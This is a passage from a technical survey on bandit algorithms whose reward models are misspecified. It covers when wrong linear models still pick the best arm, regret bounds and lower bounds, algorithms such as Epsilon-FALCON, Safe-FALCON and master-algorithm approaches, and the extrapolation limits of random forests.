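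## When does a wrong reward model still lead to the right choices?

A model can misjudge every reward and still produce the best policy, but finding one such fit doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will keep that policy. In the step-function example, refitting the model to data from the best policy produces a worse line. A wrong model still leads to the right choices if every fit the algorithm could reach ranks the best arm first.

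### An example with two arms

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example without contexts. Arm 1 has a true mean of 20 and arm 2 a true mean of 3. The model gives each arm a single feature, 3 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2, and predicts a reward of θ times that feature. No θ fits both arms, because arm 1 requires θ = 20/3, or about 6.7, and arm 2 requires θ = 3.

Suppose there is no noise and the algorithm has tried arm 1 n₁ times and arm 2 n₂ times. Least squares then gives

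θ̂ = (60n₁ + 3n₂)/(9n₁ + n₂) = w·6.7 + (1 − w)·3, with w = 9n₁/(9n₁ + n₂)

Whatever data the algorithm has collected, θ̂ is a weighted average of 6.7 and 3, so it is always positive. The model therefore always predicts a higher reward for arm 1 (3θ̂) than for the other arm (θ̂). After equally many trials of both arms, for instance, θ̂ is 6.3 and the predictions are 18.9 and 6.3. The model correctly favors arm 1, even though its prediction for the other arm is more than twice the true value.

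The model can rank the arms correctly even when its error exceeds the difference between their means. If arm 2's mean were 18, every fitted θ would lie between 6.7 and 18, and the model would still rank arm 1 first. But any θ would miss at least one of the two means by 8.5 or more, although the means differ by only 2.

The algorithm chooses correctly here largely because the better arm has the larger feature. This model can express only two rankings, with arm 1 first if θ is positive and arm 2 first if it is negative. When both means are positive, the fitted θ is positive too, so the algorithm chooses the arm with the larger feature. If arm 1 had the feature 1 and arm 2 had the feature 3, the same algorithm would choose arm 2 every time and lose 17 per round.

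### The robust observation region

For the general case, take K arms with mean rewards μ₁, …, μ_K, and describe each arm i by a vector φᵢ of d features, with d smaller than K. If the algorithm spends a share αᵢ of its rounds on arm i, then without noise it fits the θ that minimises

Σᵢ αᵢ·(μᵢ − φᵢ′θ)²

Banerjee and Gopalan define the robust observation region of arm k as the set of mean-reward vectors μ for which arm k is best and the fitted model ranks arm k first under every possible set of shares.

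A finite test covers all of the infinitely many sets of shares. For any d arms whose features are linearly independent, the d equations φᵢ′θ = μᵢ have exactly one solution, θ = Φ_d⁻¹μ_d, where Φ_d is the invertible d-by-d submatrix of the feature matrix for those arms and μ_d holds their means. The vector μ lies in the region if and only if every such solution ranks arm k first. With ten arms and three features, there are at most 120 systems to solve.

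The test relies on a 1996 theorem by Anders Forsgren, which implies that every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact solutions, just as θ̂ was an average of 6.7 and 3. If coefficient vectors all rank arm k first, so does any average of them.

Noisy rewards call for a safety margin, so suppose every mean could change by up to some δ > 0 without μ leaving the region. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that epsilon-greedy, with an exploration rate of 1/√t in round t, then has regret of order √T. LinUCB's regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Neither algorithm needs to be modified, and the bound for epsilon-greedy does not depend on how far the model is from the truth. Epsilon-greedy's random choices eventually bring every arm's average reward within δ of its true mean, and the greedy choice is then correct whatever the mix of past data. In the published version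 of *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2026), Banerjee and Gopalan offer this as an explanation of why methods with approximate reward models often work in practice.

A problem can fail the test even when the algorithm would make the right choices. If arm 2's mean were −3, the exact solution for arm 2 would be θ = −3, which ranks arm 2 first. But the fitted θ becomes negative only if the algorithm has tried arm 2 more than 20 times as often as arm 1. Without noise, a greedy algorithm that starts with one trial of each arm never tries arm 2 that often.

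### Where the step function fails the test

In the contextual version, each pair of context and arm has its own feature vector, and all pairs share one θ. There are finitely many contexts, each with positive probability. The test now considers every set of d pairs with linearly independent features. For each set, the θ that fits those d pairs exactly must rank the best arm first in every context. If the problem passes with a margin, both algorithms again have regret of order √T.

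We can apply this to the step-function example by reducing it to the four contexts 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Arm 1's means are then 0, 0, 1 and 1, and arm 2's mean is 0.5 everywhere. With a separate line for each arm, arm 1's line in an exact solution passes through its means in two contexts, and arm 2's line is always flat at 0.5. The table compares the step with a smoother curve that has the same best policy, on which arm 1's means are 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.9.

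| Contexts that determine arm 1's line | Step: arm 1 wins at | Smoother curve: arm 1 wins at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | no context | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | all four contexts | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| one below 0.5 and one above | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |

The smoother curve passes the test even though it is not a straight line. The step fails when both contexts lie on the same side of 0.5. The best policy produces such data because it tries arm 1 only at 0.7 and 0.9. A greedy algorithm that keeps all its data would keep choosing arm 1 in about one in 13 of the rounds with x = 0.3, and lose about 0.01 per round indefinitely.

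The original example also violates the assumption of finitely many contexts, because x is uniform between 0 and 1. Banerjee and Gopalan assume more arms than coefficients. A model with separate coefficients for each arm never meets this condition, although their proof for epsilon-greedy does not seem to use it. The example with arm B fails before any test is applied, because B is best at both ends of the range but not in the middle, and two straight lines cross only once, so they cannot reproduce those choices.

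### When the error is small compared with the gap

A different condition limits the size of the model's error, but lets it be larger for worse arms. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, study a fixed set of arms without contexts. Write μ(a) for the true mean of arm a and μ\* for the highest mean. They assume that some linear function f satisfies

|f(a) − μ(a)| ≤ ρ·(μ\* − μ(a))

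for every arm, with ρ below 1. The best arm has a gap of zero, so f must be exactly right there. For every other arm the error is smaller than the gap, so f stays below μ\* and has the same best arm as the truth.

This keeps the cost of misspecification in proportion to the regret itself. Let r be the regret in one round and g the amount by which f ranks the chosen arm below the best one. The error at the chosen arm is at most ρr, so

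r ≤ g + ρr, and therefore r ≤ g/(1 − ρ)

The wrong model thus multiplies regret by a constant instead of adding a fixed loss to every round. Liu, Yin and Wang prove that LinUCB's regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if ρ is below roughly 1/(8d·√(ln T)). They point out that 1/√(ln T) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but the threshold also divides this by 8d. For a trillion rounds, the theorem therefore allows an error of only about 1.2% of the gap with two features and about 0.24% with ten.

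In the example with means of 20 and 3, f is exact for arm 1 only if θ = 6.7, and its error for arm 2 is then 22% of the gap. This is far more error than the theorem allows, but Banerjee and Gopalan's result shows that LinUCB still succeeds. With means of 20 and 18, the error is larger than the gap, so no ρ below 1 exists.

Other algorithms tolerate larger model errors. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses phased elimination, which tries the remaining arms in batches and drops those that look clearly worse after each batch. The surviving arms have smaller and smaller gaps, so the permitted error shrinks along with the differences the algorithm still has to detect. This allows a ρ of order 1/√d however long the algorithm runs. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) treats the model's error as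 tampering with the rewards. It shows how to convert any algorithm that withstands such tampering into one that handles this kind of model error. It also presents a specialised algorithm that reaches the optimal rate for linear bandits, settling a question Liu, Yin and Wang had left open.

### Gaps in problems with contexts

In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), Zhang, He and colleagues assume that the mean reward is within ζ of a linear function for every context and arm. Δ is the smallest gap in mean reward between the best arm and any worse arm, across all contexts. They prove that if ζ is below the order of Δ/√d, then with high probability regret stays below a limit of order d²/Δ, however many rounds are played. They also show that some problems cannot be learned efficiently when ζ is above this level.

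The DS-OFUL algorithm chooses arms by an upper confidence bound, but it fits its model only to rounds where the chosen arm's uncertainty term, the square root in LinUCB's score, is at least a threshold Γ. More data average out noise but not misspecification, so the confidence interval needs an extra margin for the model's error. This margin grows like ζ√n when the model is fit to n observations. Only about d/Γ² rounds ever meet the threshold, up to logarithmic factors, so the margin stays bounded.

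Setting Γ requires knowing Δ. Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves a bound of the same order without using Δ, but with much larger constants.

They tested this on simulated data with 16 features, 100 arms, Δ of about 0.18 and ζ of 0.02, so Δ/√d was about 0.045. The figures are averages over 8 runs of 10,000 rounds each.

| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
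|---|---|---|
| OFUL, a version of LinUCB that uses every round | 405 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

A threshold set too high throws away data the model needs. Unmodified OFUL did quite well despite the wrong model. These results go well beyond the theorem's guarantee, which would require ζ below 0.0001 in this problem once its constants are written out.

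The researchers also tested the algorithm on photographs of cats and dogs, where it had to pick the cat using 512 image features. But they first removed every picture that a linear model could not predict to within ζ. With ζ = 0.01, about 15% of the 25,000 pictures remained. When they raised ζ to 0.5, which kept about 83%, DS-OFUL did clearly worse whatever the threshold. The experiment therefore supports the theory on data selected to satisfy the theory's condition, but gives no reason to expect ordinary data to satisfy it.

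When contexts are continuous and two arms' mean rewards change gradually, the gap is zero wherever the best arm switches and arbitrarily small nearby. Δ is then zero, so the condition cannot hold for any misspecified model. The arm B example also fails the condition, even though its step function jumps and keeps the gap at 0.5 everywhere. Any line is off by at least 0.5 near the jump, which exceeds Δ/√d, since that is only 0.25 with four coefficients.

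### Varied contexts as free exploration

Variation in the contexts can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Suppose there are two arms, each arm's feature vector is independently (1, 0) or (0, 1) in every round, and one θ determines all mean rewards. When both arms have (1, 0), the algorithm observes the first coefficient of θ whichever arm it picks, and when both have (0, 1), it observes the second. Every policy therefore learns both coefficients, so even a greedy algorithm finds the best policy.

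Slivkins and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite sets of contexts and parameters. If the arms' features vary independently and each arm's possible feature vectors span all d dimensions, the problem has no decoys and the greedy algorithm succeeds. Even tiny variation is enough in principle. They connect this result to earlier theorems by Kannan and co-authors (2018) and by Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), in which random noise with standard deviation σ perturbs every arm's features. The greedy algorithm's regret is then of order √T/σ, up to logarithmic factors, so the algorithm learns more slowly when the features vary less.

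The guarantee no longer holds if some feature direction appears in only one arm. Slivkins and colleagues give an example where only one arm has the last feature, and that feature's value is constant. The algorithm can learn the last coefficient only by trying that arm, so an algorithm that starts with too low an estimate may never correct it. The guarantee also doesn't cover models with separate coefficients for each arm, because each arm's features are zero in the other arms' blocks and so cannot span all dimensions.

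Varied contexts help only if the model generalises widely. In a d-dimensional linear model, d trials in independent directions determine the reward everywhere. But if the class contains every function with a limited rate of change, a trial in one context reveals little about distant ones, so varied contexts do not remove the decoys.

### Why variety does not protect a wrong model

When contexts vary, the greedy algorithm succeeds through the same extrapolation that misleads the algorithm when the model is misspecified. In their proof, Slivkins and colleagues collect d equations in independent directions and solve them for the true θ. If the model is wrong, there is no true θ, and different sets of d equations have different solutions.

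In the arm B example, the greedy algorithm tries B in varied contexts, but all of them lie below the bend, so these trials only make it more certain of the wrong line.

Variety can also help a wrong model by leading the algorithm to try each arm across the whole range. Suppose a second feature raised B's reward by 1 in half the cases, and the model already included that effect. At x = 1, the predicted reward of B in those cases would then be 0.8, above A's 0.5, so the algorithm would try B there, and the rewards would show that the line is too low. The theorems on greedy algorithms don't guarantee this, because they all assume realizability.

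### What a user can check before deployment

The variety of contexts is easy to check because doing so requires no rewards. A user can compute from past contexts whether each arm's features span all dimensions, and how much they vary in the direction where they vary least. But arm B's contexts would pass this check, so it is useful only to someone who already trusts the model.

The gap conditions depend on the true mean rewards, which the bandit is supposed to learn. Zhang and colleagues knew Δ in their simulation and chose the other settings by trying several combinations, which a single live trial does not allow. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan propose an algorithm that first tests whether rewards are linear and, if they are not, switches to an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores features. It works only for arms with fixed features. When Zhang and colleagues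 gave it ten rounds for the test, its average regret was 832, with a standard deviation of 880 across the eight runs.

The test for the robust observation region also needs the true means, though a randomised pilot could estimate them. In the salt trial with five two-level context variables, and a separate model for each arm with an intercept and five slopes, there are 32 contexts and at most 906,192 ways to choose six of them. A computer can easily check them all for both arms.

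Noise in the estimated means makes this test difficult to use. One of these exact fits uses a context and the five contexts that differ from it in a single variable. Its prediction for the opposite context, where all five variables differ, is the sum of the five neighbours' means minus four times the mean of the first. If the pilot had 20 trials of an arm in each context and participants opened the app 30% of the time, the standard error would be about 0.10 for each estimated mean and about 0.47 for the prediction, which is larger than any plausible effect of a notification. Running a longer pilot or assuming that some variables do not matter could reduce the prediction's standard error. For contexts where the pilot never tried an arm, there is no estimated mean to put into the test.

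## How much reward must misspecification cost, and can an algorithm limit the loss?

A user who can't check the conditions in the previous section may settle for a weaker guarantee. Under this guarantee, the algorithm may lose some reward in every round because of misspecification, but no more than a fixed multiple of the model's error. Several algorithms have such a guarantee, and its usefulness depends largely on how one measures the error.

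### Largest error and average error

Uniform misspecification is the largest error that the best available model makes for any arm in any context:

min_f max_{x,a} |f(x, a) − μ(x, a)|

where f ranges over the model class. Average misspecification uses the mean squared error instead. That error depends on which arms an algorithm tries, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues take the worst case over sampling rules p, the policies that could collect the data:

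ε² = max_p min_f E[ (f(x, a) − μ(x, a))² ]

Contexts come from the population and arms from p. The maximum includes only rules that use the context through the predictions of a model in the class, as greedy algorithms do.

A jump in the reward function can make the uniform measure large while the average stays small. In the earlier thin-slice problems, arm 1's mean reward is 0.1 up to x = 1 − w and 1 above that. A straight line has no jump, so its largest error is at least 0.45, half the height of the jump, however thin the slice is. But the flat line at 0.1 is wrong only inside the slice, so the average misspecification is at most 0.9√w. That is 0.20 for w = 0.05, 0.09 for w = 0.01 and 0.009 for w = 0.0001.

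For the step function with its jump at x = 0.5, the uniform measure is 0.5 and the average is 0.25. For the arm B example, the values are 0.3 and 0.17. In both cases, the worst sampling rule always tries the arm whose mean is not a straight line.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use a similar average. They take the largest squared error among the arms in each context that arrives, then average over rounds.

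### Where the linear term comes from

The typical guarantee has the form

R(T) ≤ (regret with a correct model) + C·ε·√K·T

where C is a constant. The first part is usually of order √T, but the second is linear in T. With two arms and ε = 0.05, it is about 0.07 per round if C is 1, or 70,000 over a million rounds.

The factor √K comes from using data on some arms to judge a policy that may choose others. Suppose the algorithm collects data with a sampling rule p and fits a model f̂. To decide whether a policy π is good, it needs the average reward of the arms that π would choose. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error of the model's answer to

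√(E[1/p(π(x) | x)]) · √(mean squared error of f̂ on the data)

With unlimited data, the second factor falls to at most ε, but not necessarily to zero. If p chooses all arms with equal probability, the first factor is √K, and the error is at most 0.07 in the example. If p tries π's arms only 1% of the time, the first factor is 10, and the limit rises to 0.5. As an algorithm explores less and less, the limit therefore grows until it no longer protects against misspecification, even though the noise in the algorithm's estimates averages out.

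An algorithm that knew ε could stop reducing its exploration at the right moment. FALCON+ explores less as its parameter γ grows. Exploration reduces reward by about K/γ per round, and the model's error reduces it by about γε². These losses are equal at γ = √K/ε, where each is about ε√K, so the algorithm would stop increasing γ there. For K = 2 and ε = 0.05, this γ is about 28, and the algorithm would still choose an arm 6% of the time if that arm's predicted reward were 0.5 below the best.

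These bounds are informative only for small errors. In the step-function example, ε√K is 0.35, but choosing between the arms by coin toss loses only 0.25 per round. For arm B, ε√K is 0.24, about three times the 0.084 that a coin toss loses.

### Why no algorithm can remove it in general

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a matching lower bound with a construction that is simplest with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 0.1 in half of the contexts and nothing in the other half, and arm 2 gives 0.1 exactly where arm 1 gives nothing. Every model in the class predicts one constant for each arm, whatever the context. The best constant is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, so ε = 0.05. The best policy gets a reward of 0.1 per round, while every policy that ignores the context averages 0.05. With K arms, the same construction gives a loss of ε√(K − 1) per round, which is 0.15 for ten arms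 and ε = 0.05.

The theorem applies only to algorithms that use the context solely through the model class. It doesn't cover running a separate bandit on each half of the contexts, which would soon find the best policy. The construction also uses one particular class, so it doesn't show that every wrong model must cause this much loss. The previous section described wrong models that cause no loss in the long run.

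In 2017, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a limit for linear bandits with fixed arms. Any algorithm with optimal regret on exactly linear problems must have regret that grows linearly with time on some problems where only a few arms deviate from linearity. To do so well on linear problems, an algorithm must rarely try arms that the linear model rules out. If one of those arms is the best, the algorithm has too little data to find out.

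Another lower bound applies to problems with many arms and d features. According to Foster and colleagues, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz show that regret must grow at least like d√T + ε√d·T. The second term can arise from a search problem. Suppose there are far more arms than rounds, and the arms' feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. One arm has reward Δ and the rest have reward zero. A linear function pointing along the best arm's features predicts Δ for that arm and almost zero for the others, so the linear model is nearly right. But the algorithm has to try the arms one at a time, because seeing a reward of zero from one arm gives it almost no information about which other arm is best. The model's error stays below ε even if Δ is of order ε√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

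This argument works only with a huge number of arms. With a few fixed arms and no contexts, an algorithm can ignore the features, estimate each arm's mean separately and avoid linear regret.

### Epsilon-FALCON keeps the fit close to random data

To prevent the drift that LinUCB shows in the step-function example, Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed Epsilon-FALCON. It works in epochs that double in length, and epoch m has four steps:

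1. For a share s of the epoch, the algorithm chooses arms uniformly at random.
2. For the rest of the epoch, it follows the FALCON+ rule with its current model.
3. It uses the random rounds to rule out models. A model stays in the running only if its total squared error on those rounds exceeds the lowest possible total by no more than an allowance of order d·ln(m/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure.
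4. Among the remaining models, it picks the one that best fits the other rounds, and uses it in the next epoch.

The number of random rounds doubles from epoch to epoch, but the allowance barely grows, so the remaining models get closer to the best linear approximation. In the step-function example, fitting arm 1 to data from the best policy gives a flat line at 1. The mean squared distance between this line and the best linear approximation, −0.25 + 1.5x, is 0.44. After 1,000 random trials of arm 1, the flat line's total squared error would be about 440 above the minimum, and after 10,000 trials about 4,400. Step 3 therefore eventually excludes the flat line, and the algorithm settles on the best policy in all but the random rounds.

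Let b be the mean squared error of the best linear approximation when arms are random. For linear models with d coefficients, regret is then at most of order

√(K·T·d·ln(ln T/δ)) + K·T·√(b/√s) + s·T

The second term is the loss from misspecification, and the third is the loss from the random rounds. A larger s lowers the second term and raises the third. The best s is of order K^(4/5)·b^(2/5), so choosing it requires knowing b. With two arms and a root mean squared error of 0.05, ignoring constants, s would be about 0.16 and each of these two terms would also be about 0.16 per round, more than twice the 0.07 from the typical bound.

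In the arm B example, Epsilon-FALCON would settle near the line 0.3 + 0.4x. It would choose B above x = 0.5 and lose about 0.034 per round, not counting the random rounds. The algorithm trapped by the pilot log loses more than twice as much, 0.078 per round.

The line −0.6 + 1.6x gives a better policy than the best linear approximation. It chooses B only when x is above 0.6875 and loses just 0.006 per round. FALCON+, which has no constraint, would get close to this line if it started with random trials. Its first good fit would be 0.3 + 0.4x, so it would then collect data on B mostly where x is above 0.5, and B's mean there is −0.6 + 1.6x. The constraint that keeps Epsilon-FALCON's fit from drifting to a worse line in the step-function example also keeps it from drifting to this better one.

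The theory requires a convex class of models, meaning the average of any two models in the class is also in the class. Linear models satisfy this, and fitting them under the constraint is an ordinary convex optimisation problem. For other convex classes, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a procedure that refits the model repeatedly, changing the weight on the random rounds until the fit just satisfies the constraint.

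### Safe-FALCON returns to an earlier policy

Krishnamurthy and colleagues took a different approach in their follow-up paper. Safe-FALCON lets the model drift but watches the rewards:

1. It runs FALCON+ in doubling epochs, with slightly more exploration than the original.
2. After each epoch, it calculates a lower confidence limit for the average reward of the sampling rule it just used, and remembers the rule with the highest limit so far.
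3. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each new epoch, and at its end, it compares its total reward with a floor. The floor is the number of rounds times the highest limit, minus a margin for noise and minus the regret that FALCON+ could have with a correct model.
4. If the total falls below the floor, it returns to the remembered rule and uses it for ever.

In the step-function example, the best policy earns 0.75 per round. If the algorithm averaged that much over the 1,024 rounds of epoch 11, with rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the lower limit would be about 0.68.

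The method works because misspecification does little harm at first. As long as noise causes more error than misspecification, regret per round falls as it would with a correct model. For a linear model with d coefficients, the error from noise is of order d/n after n observations, so it falls to ε² at about n = d/ε². With four coefficients and ε = 0.05, this takes about 1,600 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret per round is then of order ε√K, and Safe-FALCON has a record of the rule that achieved it. The algorithm doesn't need ε as an input, but it does need the rate at which the error of its regression method falls with more data.

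The constants in the proof are large. The remembered rule's guaranteed reward is within (20.3√K + √2)·ε of the best. For K = 2 and ε = 0.05, this bounds the loss at about 1.5 per round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so this guarantee is useless. For the same K, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require ε below about 0.0033. The factor 20.3√K also appears in the floor, so a moderate fall in reward triggers the switch only after many rounds.

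The simulation was more encouraging. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Safe-FALCON 50 times on the step-function example, adding a test of the average reward within each epoch. Safe-FALCON detected the problem some time after epoch 12, and its regret per round then stayed constant, whereas FALCON+ got worse again in later epochs. However, Safe-FALCON stops learning when it switches to the remembered rule, so it cannot improve on that rule if it is mediocre.

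The reward test also can't detect that an untried choice would earn more. An algorithm stuck on the wrong policy for arm B earns a steady 0.506 per round, so the test would never find a drop in reward. Safe-FALCON's early epochs protect it from getting stuck this way, because it chooses arms almost at random during them and so tries B everywhere.

### A master algorithm with several guesses

Foster and colleagues note that ε, which an algorithm could use to set its exploration, does not seem possible to estimate without knowing the true mean rewards. They therefore run several copies of an algorithm, each with a different guess of ε, and use a second bandit algorithm, the master, to choose among them.

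The copies build on SquareCB, which uses essentially the same sampling formula as FALCON+ but updates its model after every round. Their guesses for ε are e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on, with about ln T copies. A million rounds would require 13 copies, with guesses from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. If the true ε is 0.05, the third copy's guess of 0.0498 is almost exactly right.

In each round, the master picks one copy at random according to its current probabilities. That copy receives the context, chooses an arm and updates its model with the reward. The master then uses the same reward to adjust its probabilities.

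The original problem can recur in the master's choice among copies. A good copy may do badly in its first few rounds, so that the master rarely chooses it and it gets little data to improve with. Foster and colleagues deal with this in two ways. Each copy gives more weight to its data when the master chooses it rarely, and adjusts its exploration to match. The master's regret bound also contains a negative term that grows in magnitude as the probability of choosing a copy falls, and this term cancels the extra regret from the copy's slower learning. The cancellation doesn't require knowing ε, because being chosen rarely increases the copy's regret from learning but not its regret from misspecification.

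For a finite number of arms, the expected regret is at most of order

√(K·T·R_sq·ln T) + ε·√K·T

where R_sq measures how well the regression method predicts. More precisely, it limits the method's total squared prediction error over the T rounds, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. For linear models with d coefficients, it is of order d·ln T.

The regression method must satisfy this limit for any sequence of contexts and arms, which is a stronger requirement than Safe-FALCON's, which covers only independent draws from one distribution. The master algorithm's guarantee therefore holds for any sequence of contexts fixed in advance, including one that follows trends or seasons.

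Foster and colleagues also extend the method to very large sets of arms. If each arm has d features and the mean reward is roughly linear in them, √d replaces √K in the misspecification term. This term matches the lower bound of Lattimore and co-authors, so its dependence on ε is the best possible without knowing ε in advance.

| | Epsilon-FALCON | Safe-FALCON | Master algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
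| Measure of error | mean squared error b with random arms | ε for the worst sampling rule | ε for the worst arm in each context that arrives |
| Long-run loss per round, constants aside | K^(4/5)·b^(2/5) with the best s | ε√K | ε√K |
| Needs the size of the error | yes, to set s well | no | no |
| Contexts | independent draws | independent draws | any sequence fixed in advance |
| Model class | convex | any with a known rate of estimation | any with a suitable online regression method |
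| Computation | one constrained fit per epoch | one ordinary fit per epoch | one prediction and update per round, about ln T copies to store |

When its epochs double in length, Safe-FALCON needs only about 20 fits for a million rounds, which makes it the easiest of these algorithms to run with standard regression software.

### Algorithms that compete with a class of policies

An agnostic algorithm makes no assumption about the form of the rewards. It is designed to earn as much reward as the best policy in a set Π that the user supplies. It can estimate the reward of every policy in Π from the same data by inverse propensity weighting, so it has no reward model that could be wrong.

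Krishnamurthy and colleagues called ILTCB, which Agarwal and co-authors published in 2014, the state of the art. For a finite set of policies Π, its regret against the best policy in Π is of order √(K·T·ln|Π|), up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies. In the step-function example, Π could contain 101 rules of the form "choose arm 1 above c", with c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 3,000, or 0.003 per round. The greedy algorithm that settles on a threshold of 0.42 loses about 0.04 per round.

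The set can be large without adding much regret. With a billion policies, the bound is still only about 6,400. But as Foster and colleagues point out, the bound compares the algorithm with the best policy in the set, not the best policy overall. In the arm B example, the best rule of the form "choose B above c" still loses 0.006 per round because it never chooses B at low x. In the lower-bound construction, an agnostic algorithm would also lose 0.05 per round if Π contained only policies that ignore the context.

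The main obstacle is computing. In every epoch, ILTCB has to construct a probability distribution over policies that explores enough without losing too much reward. To find each policy in this distribution, it must solve

max_π Σᵢ r̂ᵢ(π(xᵢ))

where r̂ᵢ(a) is the estimated reward of arm a in round i. This is a classification problem in which some mistakes cost more than others, and an exact solution is generally out of reach for large sets of policies. In practice, programs use heuristics. A simplified version called Online Cover limits the number of policies in the distribution, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee for it. Regression-based algorithms avoid this search, since a single fitted model gives the probability of every arm in every context.

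### New settings in 2026

Recent papers extend the theory to more settings, but several of them go back to uniform misspecification. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, generalise FALCON to large sets of arms. Their algorithm, OE2D, fits a reward model f̂ at the start of each epoch. For a finite set of arms, it then chooses the probabilities p in each context to minimise

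maxₐ [ f̂(x, a) + 1/(γ·p(a)) ] − Σₐ p(a)·f̂(x, a)

The fraction penalises small probabilities, especially for arms with high predictions. The solution is a variant of the FALCON+ formula. A different penalty replaces 1/p(a) for models with d features or for continuous sets of arms.

If the best model is within ε of the truth everywhere, the misspecification term is again of order ε√K·T, with d in place of K for linear models. But the algorithm has to know ε. It sets

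γ = √( K / (ε² + ln(|F|·T/δ)/n) )

where |F| is the number of models in the class and n is the number of rounds up to the end of the previous epoch. As n grows, γ levels off at √K/ε, the value at which exploration and model error cost the same. For K = 2 and ε = 0.05, it never exceeds 28.

Safe-FALCON doesn't require such knowledge and uses the weaker average measure. OE2D's advantages are its range of settings and its separate regret bound for each context. Qin and Zhang suggest that the separate bounds could help guarantee treatment quality for every patient. But each bound depends on the model's squared error in that context, so the guarantee is weakest for the patients the model describes worst.

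Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, study contexts that depend on the previous context, for example when the arms available in one round depend on those available in the round before. They reduce the problem to a linear bandit with a fixed set of artificial arms. Each artificial arm stands for a coefficient vector θ, and its features are the long-run average features of the real arm that ranks first under θ. When the linear bandit algorithm picks an artificial arm, the system plays the real arm that ranks first under θ in the current context.

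The linear bandit algorithm receives each reward only after a delay of at least ln T/(1 − β) rounds, where β is between 0 and 1 and is higher when contexts change more slowly. By then, the information used to make a choice is almost useless for predicting the context in which that choice takes effect. For a million rounds and β = 0.8, the delay is about 70 rounds. Misspecification is again uniform, and the loss it causes is of order ε√d·T up to a logarithmic factor, for constant β.

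Buyukkalayci and colleagues tested the method on recordings from microphones spread across an outdoor site of about 10,000 square metres. The algorithm had to select microphones close to a moving vehicle. In one version, the reward was a nonlinear function of distance, so the linear model was misspecified. The new algorithms had higher regret than LinUCB at first and lower regret later. The experiment did not vary the amount of misspecification, ε, so it doesn't test how the loss grows with ε.

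A change in the objective can make the cost much smaller. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study bandits that pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a setup that developers use when they fine-tune language models. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best policy then gives arm a a probability proportional to

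π_ref(a | x)·exp(η·μ(x, a))

Small errors in the rewards change these probabilities slightly, and near the optimum a slight change lowers the objective by even less. Suppose two arms have equal rewards, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and η = 1. If the model overestimates one arm's reward by 0.05 and underestimates the other's by 0.05, the objective falls by only about 0.00125 per round. The misspecification term in Hong and colleagues' bound is therefore of order ε²·T instead of ε·T. The bound measures loss against a policy that already gives up some reward to stay close to the reference, and the algorithm must be given the uniform error in advance.

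## Do forests and other flexible models avoid the failure?

An algorithm can use a model flexible enough to fit almost any reward function, rather than limit the loss from a wrong model. Random forests are a popular choice because they can pick up thresholds and interactions that nobody specified in advance. A forest would find the bend in arm B's rewards if it had trials of B in every context, but the pilot log has no trials of B beyond the bend, so a forest fitted to that log cannot find it.

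### How trees and forests predict

A regression tree divides the contexts into regions called leaves and predicts the average reward within each leaf. To grow a tree, the algorithm chooses the feature and threshold whose split most reduces the squared error, then splits each part the same way until the leaves are small. In a standard forest the candidate thresholds are midpoints between neighbouring observations, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes, so no split can fall beyond the last observation.

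A random forest averages many such trees. Each tree gets its own bootstrap sample and considers only a random subset of the features, so the trees make different errors and averaging cancels some of them.

An honest tree uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to compute the averages. Bladt and Lemvig (2026), in *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests*, write its prediction as

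T(x) = Σᵢ 1{xᵢ ∈ L(x)}·rᵢ / N(x)

where L(x) is the leaf that contains x, the sum runs over the second part of the data, and N(x) counts how many of those observations fall in the leaf. Without honesty, a split that looks good partly by luck also exaggerates the difference between its two leaves. But honesty leaves less data for each task. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared the two approaches on 7,500 benchmark data sets, using forests that estimate treatment effects. They found that honesty by default can require up to 27% more data for the same accuracy.

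Honest or not, a forest predicts a weighted average of the rewards in its training data, so its predictions never leave the range of those rewards. In *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019), forests failed to beat linear regression at forecasting corn yields, partly because some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) shows the same limit. When astronomers raised the mass of one planet's star past the training range, the forest's predicted radius for the planet stayed constant.

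### Arm B at the far end

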